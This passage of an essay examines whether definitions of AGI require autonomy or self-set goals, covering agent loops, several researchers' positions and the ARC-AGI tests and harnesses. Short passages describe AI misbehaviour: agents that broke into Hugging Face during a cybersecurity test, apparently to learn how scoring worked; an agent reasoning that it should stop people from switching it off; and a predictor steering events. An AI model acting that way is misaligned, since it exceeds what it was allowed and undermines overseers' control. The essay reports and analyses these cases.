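The loop contains no knowledge of the task, and a competent programmer could write it in an afternoon. It would be strange if adding it turned a system that wasn't AGI into one that was. Lambert calls that "a stupid answer" in Interconnects and predicts that "No one will accept that. The goalposts will move."

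The loop replaces the person who would otherwise keep asking "What next?" It gives the model the opportunity to work alone, but not the ability to do so well. Consider two models that both choose the right next step 99% of the time. The first never notices its mistakes, while the second catches and repairs nine out of ten. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, and mistakes are independent of each other, their chances of finishing are as follows:

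| | 1 step | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repairs a mistake | 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Repairs nine mistakes in ten | 99.9% | 90% | 61% |

Someone asking each model a series of separate questions would barely notice the difference between them. But when the models are run in a loop, only the second is much use for long jobs.

If a model does well in an agent loop, it already had the necessary abilities, just as a pianist can still play the piano when there isn't one in the room. If it does badly, it lacked something other than the loop. So we should judge a model by what it could do in a loop, whether or not anyone has put it in one. DeepMind's researchers applied the same principle when they chose to count what a system can do even if nobody uses it.

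The software around a model usually does more than repeat a request. It may keep notes for a model that can't form lasting memories, or give it instructions for dividing up the work. People use notebooks and checklists too, so needing such help doesn't necessarily disqualify the model as AGI. But if programmers have to write new software for every kind of job, some of the system's generality comes from the programmers.

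Companies now sell coding agents that run language models in loops, and people still disagree about AGI, much as Lambert expected. This doesn't mean anyone moved the goalposts. Since 2018, OpenAI's Charter has defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work, and running a model in a loop can provide only the autonomy.

### Long projects as tasks

A middle position is that a definition of AGI can imply autonomy without listing it as a separate requirement. If an AGI has to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and one of those tasks is running a project for several weeks, then it needs autonomy to do that task.

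The Oracle leaves some of the cognitive work of a long project to its user. If you were organising a conference with its help, it would tell you what to look for in a venue and write a perfect letter to the caterer. But you would have to notice that the caterer hadn't replied, remember that one of the speakers uses a wheelchair, and decide which of the day's six problems could wait. Defenders of question-answering systems might reply that a long project is only a series of short tasks, each of which a chatbot could do, but that description leaves out this work.

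*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses the destination and the car works out how to get there. The taxi would be useless to most people if they had to specify every action, and it can't wait for instructions when it has a split second to avoid an accident. It needs autonomy to do an ordinary job, even though it doesn't choose the destination.

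How much this matters depends on what "almost all" means. Suppose that in two weeks an employee does 40 short tasks of 15 minutes each and spends the other 70 hours on one project. A system that can do only the short tasks can do 98% of the tasks (40 of 41), but only 12.5% of the work measured by time (10 of 80 hours). Chen and colleagues' original definition doesn't specify whether to count tasks or hours. Someone who counts hours and says that a chatbot isn't AGI is applying that definition without adding to it.

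The middle position is also easy to test, because testers can give a system a long project and see whether it finishes. Under this position, a system that managed the work of an entire company on its owner's instructions would count as AGI. That wouldn't satisfy people who require self-set goals, and no list of tasks could, because every task on a test is assigned by somebody. A test can include choosing a research problem, which a chatbot will do if asked, but it can't include choosing one unprompted.

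## Definitions that require a system to act or to set its own goals

Several researchers explicitly require an AGI to act independently or to set its own goals. Some think general intelligence is impossible without agency. Others have in mind work that a passive system can't do, and others want the term to pick out the most dangerous machines. We need to consider these reasons separately, because a good argument for requiring autonomy may not support requiring self-set goals.

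### Jaeger's argument from living things

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher at the University of Vienna, makes the strongest claim. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists seven abilities as the minimum for general intelligence. He thinks algorithms can manage reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He denies that they can use common sense, deal with ambiguity, find new ways to represent what they know, or set and adjust their own goals. His argument about goals goes like this:

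1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they build and maintain themselves.
3. Algorithms don't build themselves, and their goals always come from outside.
4. So no algorithm of the present kind can have general intelligence, however well it performs.

Biologists call this self-building autopoiesis. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats. The fats form a membrane that maintains the chemistry the proteins need to fold into working shapes, and some of those proteins help make more proteins and fats. If the process stops, the cell dies, so staying alive is a goal that nobody had to give it. Jaeger counts even a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent, though it has no thoughts or intentions. A program, by contrast, spends no effort on continuing to exist, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs.

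Jaeger says he includes self-set goals to capture the everyday meaning of "general intelligence". But a wartime codebreaker who worked only on the messages her superiors gave her wouldn't seem less intelligent for that. Jaeger could reply that she was able to set her own goals and did so outside work, but he would still have to show that her codebreaking depended on this ability.

Jaeger supports this by arguing that real-world problems don't arrive well defined, so somebody has to decide which of countless facts are relevant before solving one. He thinks things can be relevant only to a being that needs something, as food is to a bacterium. But an assigned goal can also make things relevant. A lifeguard paid to protect other people's children notices when a child stops splashing and ignores the colour of the towels. Testers can check Jaeger's claim if he means that algorithms will do badly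 at vague and ambiguous tasks, but no test result could count against it if he would call any success mimicry.

The second step has a different problem: self-maintenance explains the bacterium's goal much better than it explains a child's decision to dam a stream. Nobody assigned the bacterium its goal, but it can't exchange that goal for another, whereas the child has formed a new one. Jaeger says that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit their relatives or others of their species, and he treats human suicide as a rare exception. That doesn't explain why somebody would spend thirty years on a mathematical proof that helps nobody survive. Only living things have formed such goals so far, but that doesn't show that a system must be alive to form them.

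Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the third step. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense". He says it is easy to produce systems with goals that nobody gave them, and that we rarely see such goals in popular models because developers train them out.

In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end anyway. Nobody had assigned that goal. The agent hadn't chosen it, but the bacterium didn't choose to want food either. If a goal counts as a creature's own because nobody gave it, algorithms can have goals of their own. Jaeger would answer that the bacterium's goal keeps the bacterium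 in existence, while the agent's goal does nothing for the agent. That is a real difference between a living thing and a nonliving one, but it doesn't show which of them is intelligent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to the research organisation METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Agents that exceed their assigned scope like this show a good deal of autonomy, but this doesn't establish that they set their own goals, because an agent can ignore every limit on a task while still pursuing the task.

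In *The Start Button Problem* (2025), Vincenzo Calderonio, a legal researcher in Italy, gives a simpler reason for denying that machines act. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots change the car's design to do without it. Calderonio denies that they decided to do this, because their program included the ability to adapt from the beginning. He adds that a machine, unlike an organism, can't refuse to respond to an input such as the press of its start button.

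Chatbots refuse requests every day, but only because developers trained them to. The larger problem is that whoever starts a process doesn't necessarily choose its later goals. Parents start a child's life, but that doesn't make the child's ambitions theirs. Knowing who pressed the start button is more useful for deciding who should be responsible for the damage if one of those cars crashes, which is Calderonio's main interest.

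Jaeger concedes that programs can imitate self-production, but he denies that the imitation would be alive. One of his reasons is that computers keep software and hardware separate, while a cell's genetic instructions help to build the machinery that reads them. A simulated cell wouldn't need food, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator does give correct answers. Jaeger's conclusion about intelligence follows only if a simulation of intelligence wouldn't be intelligent, and facts about cells can't establish that.

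Jaeger's position has been consistent since before ChatGPT came out. A 2022 paper he wrote with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman, which Calderonio quotes, already required a "truly general AI" to identify and refine its own goals. The list of seven abilities comes from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat, and the theory of autopoiesis dates from the 1970s, so Jaeger's reasons don't depend on how well chatbots perform. He expects that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biology laboratory, so a system that builds and maintains itself might satisfy him. We could check for that, but it is a test for life, and a machine that did every human job could fail it even though a bacterium passes.

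### Doing a scientist's work

Other definitions include agency because of what people want AGI for. In Nilsson's employment test of 2005 and OpenAI's Charter of 2018, that purpose is paid work in general. For Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, it is science. His 2025 paper, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an "artificial scientist" has to plan and perform useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance exploring to gain knowledge against using it. Bennett says this requires "autonomy, agency, motives".

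Suppose a chemist has 20 production runs left this year. Her usual catalyst yields 60 grams a run. A new one will yield either 30 or 80 grams every time, with equal probability. On average that is 55 grams, so if she had only one run left she should use the old catalyst. With 20 runs, she should try the new one once and then keep whichever is better:

| | New catalyst yields 80 g | New catalyst yields 30 g | Average |
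|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries it | 1,200 g | 1,200 g | 1,200 g |
| Tries it once, keeps the better one | 20 × 80 = 1,600 g | 30 + 19 × 60 = 1,170 g | 1,385 g |

The experiment is worth the risk because the chemist has time to use what she learns. A chatbot can do this calculation if somebody gives it the numbers, but in a real laboratory nobody does. The chemist has to notice that the new catalyst might be worth trying, estimate the odds from what she has read, and make similar decisions for months as results come in. This is a good reason for a definition of AGI to require autonomy.

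The need to explore and exploit is a poor reason to require self-set goals. A chemist whose employer wants a cheaper fertiliser can do both as well as one who chose the project herself. Bennett also has a theoretical reason for putting goals into the definition. He doesn't think intelligence can be a property of software alone, because the same program may succeed in one robot's body and fail in another's, and the people who judge its success are part of its environment. He therefore judges the whole system by the tasks it completes. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the same tasks and some extra ones.

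That rule can't rank most pairs. A surgeon and a plumber, for example, can each do things the other can't, so neither counts as more adaptable. We also can't tell whether a machine has matched a human scientist unless someone specifies which tasks the scientist completes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar system in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it "powerful AI" because he considers the term AGI imprecise and full of hype. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could use a computer in every way a remote worker can. People could give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it would do them on its own "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. Millions of copies could run at once, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.

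Amodei lists the Nobel-level ability under "pure intelligence", which he defines as general problem-solving, and lists autonomy separately. He therefore seems to agree with Chen and colleagues that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. He adds autonomy because he is asking how quickly AI could cure diseases. Biologists often lack good data, and a system that only analyses existing data can't produce more. His "virtual biologist" would invent new methods and run experiments, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. Amodei doesn't require the system to set its own goals, since the employee he compares it to asks for clarification to find out what somebody else wants.

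The reasons based on work stand up well to the charge of moving the goalposts. Nilsson and OpenAI published theirs long before ChatGPT. Bennett's and Amodei's came later, but laboratories needed somebody to run their experiments before language models existed, and would still need somebody if the models had failed. The requirement is also easy to test by assigning a system a project that takes weeks. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and that year he repeated his passage about tasks that take hours, days or weeks almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He kept this standard even though an easier one would have benefited him, since his company sells AI that does long tasks.

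### Autonomy as a source of danger

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists "autonomous goal-pursuit" as one of several definitions of AGI. This definition describes systems that can independently formulate and pursue complex goals "without human specification of methods", which seems to combine self-set goals with autonomy. The report adds that a system could be an AGI by economic definitions and still lack the goal-pursuit that worries safety researchers. It gives OpenAI's Charter as an example of an economic definition, but its paraphrase omits the Charter's words "highly autonomous".

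Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so the A stands for more than "artificial". TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, a report of an interview with him, calls this combination "autonomous general intelligence". An auction bot that bids by itself is autonomous but narrow and not very intelligent. AlphaGo was superhuman but could only play Go. A chatbot is general, but a person has to keep telling it what to do. Aguirre thinks having all three is what makes humans so effective. He also thinks a machine that matched or exceeded top experts in all three could replace people entirely and would be impossible to control.

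He wants governments to stop anyone from building such a machine. Among other measures, he proposes strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as people can control it and it doesn't combine all three properties at a dangerous level.

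Autonomy can be dangerous even if people choose all of a system's goals, so we have a reason to care about it whether or not machines ever form their own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an innocent goal can lead to dangerous subgoals. An agent told only to keep a website running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since the website might go down without it.

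Aguirre's argument mainly concerns losing control of machines. A system with no autonomy can still be dangerous if it explains to a terrorist how to make a weapon, because the terrorist can act on the instructions. RAND's report makes the more general point that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI by any definition. A law that applied only to Aguirre's triple combination would miss these cases. A company could also easily avoid such a law by selling a model that only answers questions and leaving customers to run it in a loop.

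Aguirre's autonomy requirement is a fairly new part of the meaning of AGI. He published it in March 2025, when general chatbots were already common. The fear behind it is much older. Bengio and colleagues trace the argument about dangerous subgoals to 2012 work by Nick Bostrom, among others, and Gubrud's 1997 paper was already about the danger of war. Aguirre's essay classes models from 2024 as weak AGI, a category for systems that perform at an average human level on many tasks, so he doesn't use the requirement to deny that machines have succeeded. The weakest point of his definition is measurement, since he gives no threshold for "high" autonomy, and a company facing strict liability would certainly argue about where to set one.

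Amodei's powerful AI would come close to meeting Aguirre's definition of full AGI. Both men require the system to be autonomous, though Amodei hopes it will cure diseases and Aguirre wants governments to forbid it.

### Intelligence without agency, and agency without intelligence

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio shares Aguirre's fear but doesn't make agency part of AGI. He and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have great intelligence and as little agency as possible. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system only to explain what it observes, rather than to achieve goals as today's agents are trained to do.

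Bengio and colleagues argue, against Bennett, that a system can form hypotheses and design good experiments without humanlike agency. Suppose a crop is failing because of either a fungus or a lack of zinc. Spraying fungicide on one field would help only if the cause is a fungus, while extra water would do nothing in either case. A system that can estimate the likely results under each theory can work out that spraying is the more informative experiment, even if it has no goal of saving the crop.

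This works for choosing an experiment, but people would still have to ask for one, spray the field, and report the results. Bennett's scientist does all of that itself. So Bengio and colleagues may be right that scientific reasoning needs little agency, and Bennett may also be right that a scientist's job needs a lot.

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. A forecast that a candidate will lose may keep her supporters at home. If a system learned that it could make its forecasts come true this way, it might use them to steer events. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. They would also train it towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers.

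The 2025 paper suggests using Scientist AI to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. Blocking an action changes what happens, so such a safeguard has some agency in the weakest sense. The paper sets out a research plan, and it is not yet known whether a system trained this way would be as capable as an agent or stay as passive as its designers intend.

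The philosopher Luciano Floridi separates agency and intelligence the other way round. In papers from 2023 and 2025, he describes AI as agency without intelligence, because he thinks machines can act successfully without understanding anything. In 2004, he and Jeff Sanders proposed that an agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its own state without an outside stimulus, and adapt how it behaves. None of this requires a mind or a living body.

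Floridi has pointed out that machines often succeed because we arrange the world to suit them. A dishwasher doesn't need to understand plates because we put them in a box designed around the machine. This explains less of the success of an agent that navigates websites and software designed for people. Floridi can still say that such an agent understands nothing, but then he is using "intelligence" to mean understanding. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, so an agent that did this well would be intelligent by their definition.

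Jaeger and Floridi could agree on how a coding agent behaves and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Jaeger says it isn't, because it doesn't maintain itself, while Floridi says it is, because it interacts and adapts. They agree that it isn't intelligent.

### A capable system that never acts

Imagine that Bengio and colleagues succeed, and their system answers any question in any field better than the best human expert. It never starts anything, and it does nothing except answer. The definitions in this section would classify it differently:

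| | Is it AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger | No | It doesn't build itself or set its own goals |
| Bennett | No | It designs experiments but doesn't perform them |
| Amodei | Not "powerful AI" | It has the "pure intelligence" but can't work alone for weeks |
| Aguirre | Not full AGI | It lacks autonomy, and would be Tool AI if people could reliably control it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Probably | They use AGI for systems with intelligence comparable to humans |

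Floridi isn't in the table because his account doesn't set a standard for AGI. If the system's answers covered enough kinds of task, DeepMind's researchers would call it an AGI and give it a low rating on their separate autonomy scale.

Bengio and colleagues themselves accept that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". Their system would therefore fail a definition that includes long projects among the tasks, though it would pass one that requires only knowledge and reasoning.

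Both answers could mislead the public. If a government announced that the system wasn't AGI, people might not realise that it could answer a terrorist's questions as well as a doctor's. If the government announced that it was AGI, they might expect it to take over their jobs by itself. The phrase "agentic AGIs", which Bengio and colleagues use when they warn about machines that pursue goals, avoids some of this trouble because it leaves room for an AGI that isn't an agent.

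## The ARC-AGI tests, from static puzzles to interactive games

The first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids, and a system that only answers questions could do well on it. The third version, from March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar games in which a system has to act, watch what happens and work out for itself what counts as winning. The designers added agency while machines were getting better at their test, which looks like moving the goalposts. But they also published what they thought each version would prove, mostly before a machine had solved that version.

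### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then at Google, designed the first ARC puzzles to accompany a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice.

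Suppose Nadia and Sam each play 20 games of backgammon, and Nadia ends up playing much better than Sam. By this definition she is more intelligent, because she gained more skill from the same experience. The comparison would be unfair if she had grown up playing a similar game, and we would learn little from it if we tested them only on positions they had already practised.

Chollet used the definition to answer McCorduck's complaint that critics dismiss whatever a computer learns to do. People who play chess well must have learned it, so their skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not the same evidence, because its programmers may have done the learning. He concluded that a machine could demonstrate intelligence only by learning a broad range of new tasks. This gives critics a reason to discount past victories, but it also commits them to accepting that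 kind of learning as a success.

The definition doesn't require a system to set its own goals. In Chollet's mathematical model, each task comes with a scoring function, and he didn't try to explain why a system would pursue a high score. He also denied having found the "one true" definition.

### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them secret. Each shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle, then bounces off. The solver gets a new grid with a line and an obstacle, and must draw the finished version with every cell correct. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge. They rely on ideas people seem to have from birth or soon after, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

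The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The second result cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public puzzles.

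Machines now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether these scores show the competence the puzzles were meant to measure, or whether a model that solves one puzzle might fail to apply the same rule to a closely related one.

In March 2025, ARC Prize, a foundation started by Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released the second version (ARC Prize, 2025). The new version kept the grids but made the puzzles harder for machines. The foundation removed puzzles that brute-force search had solved and added kinds that reasoning models failed, such as puzzles with several interacting rules or with a rule that changes with context. It also began to report what each system cost to run. An early estimate put o3's score at about 4%.

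For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two people found the solution within two attempts, which is what ARC Prize means by a human score of 100%. The average participant solved 60% of the puzzles. They are easy in the sense that ordinary people can solve them without training, but most of us would get quite a few wrong.

### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 short games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The foundation lists four abilities a player needs: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out a series of moves.

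ARC-AGI-3 tests goal-directed action and a modest amount of autonomy, but not self-set goals, which seem to be the strongest kind of agency. The paper calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and refers to the agent's "own intrinsic drive", but the designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the instructions tell every model that its goal is to win. The player has to discover an assigned goal, as a new employee might work out what the boss wants from what gets praised. The autonomy is modest because the games are short, and people who solved one typically needed about eight minutes.

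ARC Prize also changed the format because it suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many similar grid puzzles. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, though nobody had told it about them. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

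### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize scores systems by how few actions they need. Thinking costs nothing, and only moves in the game count. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Squaring punishes trial and error, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels also count for more. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels, and a system gets stuck on the fourth:

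| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The system scores 3.03 out of 15, or about 20%, although it finished three of the five levels. Counting actions fits Chollet's definition well, because each action gives the player more experience, and a quick learner needs less of it.

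The scoring also made machines look worse in the publicity than they were. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that some people finished every game, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it used ARC Prize's own records of play.

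Differences in visual perception may also explain some of the gap. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games, on which people no longer had an efficiency advantage. The copies were approximate because parts of the originals are essentially spatial.

ARC Prize soon made the scoring slightly more generous. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. By 20 April the foundation was using a more typical good player as the baseline and giving a small bonus for beating it. The best launch score had been 0.37%. Under the new scoring it was 0.50%, held by Claude Opus 4.6.

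### How quickly machines caught up

| Version | Released | Early score | Nearly or fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 4% (o3 preview) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

In July 2026 the official ARC-AGI-3 scores were 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the same basic conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own memory features. Going by the higher score, the third version of the test lasted just over five months, compared with about 20 months for the second and five years for the first.

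ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but acknowledged that it was wrong. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The latest results come from a small news site. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with those features. The winning system in the year's open-source contest, whose entries must run offline, scored 72.56%.

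### Two harnesses and the question of memory

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that runs it in a loop and keeps its memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the ARC-AGI-3 rules don't specify how a harness should manage memory, tools or planning. Every score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, the software that connects it to the games, because it worried that scores would otherwise reflect the programmers' cleverness. Its early tests supported this concern. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

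OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official software threw away a model's private reasoning after every move. The software also dropped the oldest parts of the record of play once it became too long. Sol still had a list of its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (which it calls compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

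ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The difference was enormous for Astra, whose users can set how much it reasons before answering:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
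|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the last row, where Astra using OpenAI's adapter with no reasoning beats Astra using the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The article is right that many reports, including an earlier one from The Next Web, unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no strategy for the games and only keeps more of what Astra has seen and thought.

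Whether that memory is part of the system under test matters for agency. A player may work out the aim of a game on move 10 and still need to pursue it on move 60. If the software deletes the plan, the model can't pursue a goal for long, even if it is good at finding one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues may have been describing the software as much as the models when they complained that language models "lack persistent goals".

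A detective who forgot everything about a case each night except what was in her notes would solve fewer cases than her colleagues. We could conclude that she needs better notes, but not that she reasons badly. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Chollet also wrote in 2019 that his definition of intelligence covers memory.

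It seems reasonable to count memory that comes with a product and works for any task, but to exclude software built for the test. The ARC-AGI-3 paper objects to harnesses designed around its games, whereas OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On this view, 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do as a product, and 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is a fair goal, but the machine would have to play without a kind of memory that every human player had.

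Results from other harnesses are harder to judge. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%, but Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself. The boundary between model and harness may also become harder to draw, because a model that builds its own harness can hardly owe its success to someone else's. When testers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would walk.

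### What the designers said in advance

In 2019 Chollet predicted that a program that matched people on ARC-AGI-1 could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the computer scientist Allen Newell's disappointed hopes for chess programs. When o3 did well in 2024, he wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. He was retreating from his 2019 prediction, but he had presented it as uncertain and had never promised to call a program that succeeded AGI.

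Chollet was also interested in tests that involve acting before any machine had succeeded at the grid puzzles. The 2019 paper lists the lack of interaction as a weakness of the puzzles, because people solve real problems by forming a guess, trying it and revising it. He suggested letting solvers ask for new examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. He also proposed measuring how much experience a system needs to learn new variants of a game, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 does.

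ARC Prize asked for agency well before anyone won its main prize for ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored only 24%. ARC Prize had already announced, in its December 2024 post about o3, that it had begun work on a third version of the test with a completely different format. It held a preview contest with a few of its games in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games would require.

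The public may have expected more from the third version. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed its headline claim to the foundation, but reported a weaker one from Chollet, that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra's success, ARC Prize agreed that Astra had made "meaningful progress towards generalization" and that it "clears this bar", but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It added that it had said at launch that solving the games wouldn't prove AGI. This is consistent with Chollet's claim, but not with Semafor's headline. Putting "AGI" in a test's name also makes such misunderstandings likely, and Brockman had cited Astra's score when he announced the "AGI era".

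### A rule that ARC Prize can keep renewing

ARC Prize changes its tests but intends to keep the same rule for recognizing AGI. Chollet wrote in the December 2024 post that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. ARC Prize adopted this as a definition three months later. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the remaining gap as "definitionally a moving target", so the foundation is open about its plan to replace each test.

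The rule's wording is fixed, and it has some content, since a machine that did everything people find easy would satisfy it. But one new puzzle that people find easy and the machine can't solve would show that AGI is absent, and no finite search can show that no such puzzle exists. ARC Prize hasn't said how long designers must search before they give up. According to TBPN Digest's account of an interview with Knoop, *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize plans yearly releases up to a fifth version, so it evidently expects to keep finding gaps for a while.

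ARC Prize also uses the word "easy" loosely. A game could qualify for ARC-AGI-3 if only two out of ten people finished it, which isn't easy for regular people in the ordinary sense, although many games had higher completion rates. In any case, a single gap in ability is weak evidence against general intelligence. A colour-blind person may struggle with a puzzle that most people find trivial, and nobody concludes that he lacks general intelligence.

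ARC Prize could make the rule much firmer by deciding in advance when to stop. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people while preparing the third version. For the next one, it could publish the share of candidate games that most people solve and the best current model doesn't. It could also agree to declare the gap between people and models closed if its designers worked for a year without producing any such games.

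By September 2026 ARC Prize hadn't announced a fourth version, but it was considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again. Neither is easy for ordinary people. Unless ARC Prize can devise simple versions that untrained people could manage in an afternoon, it would break its own rule by testing them. The charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer if it did.
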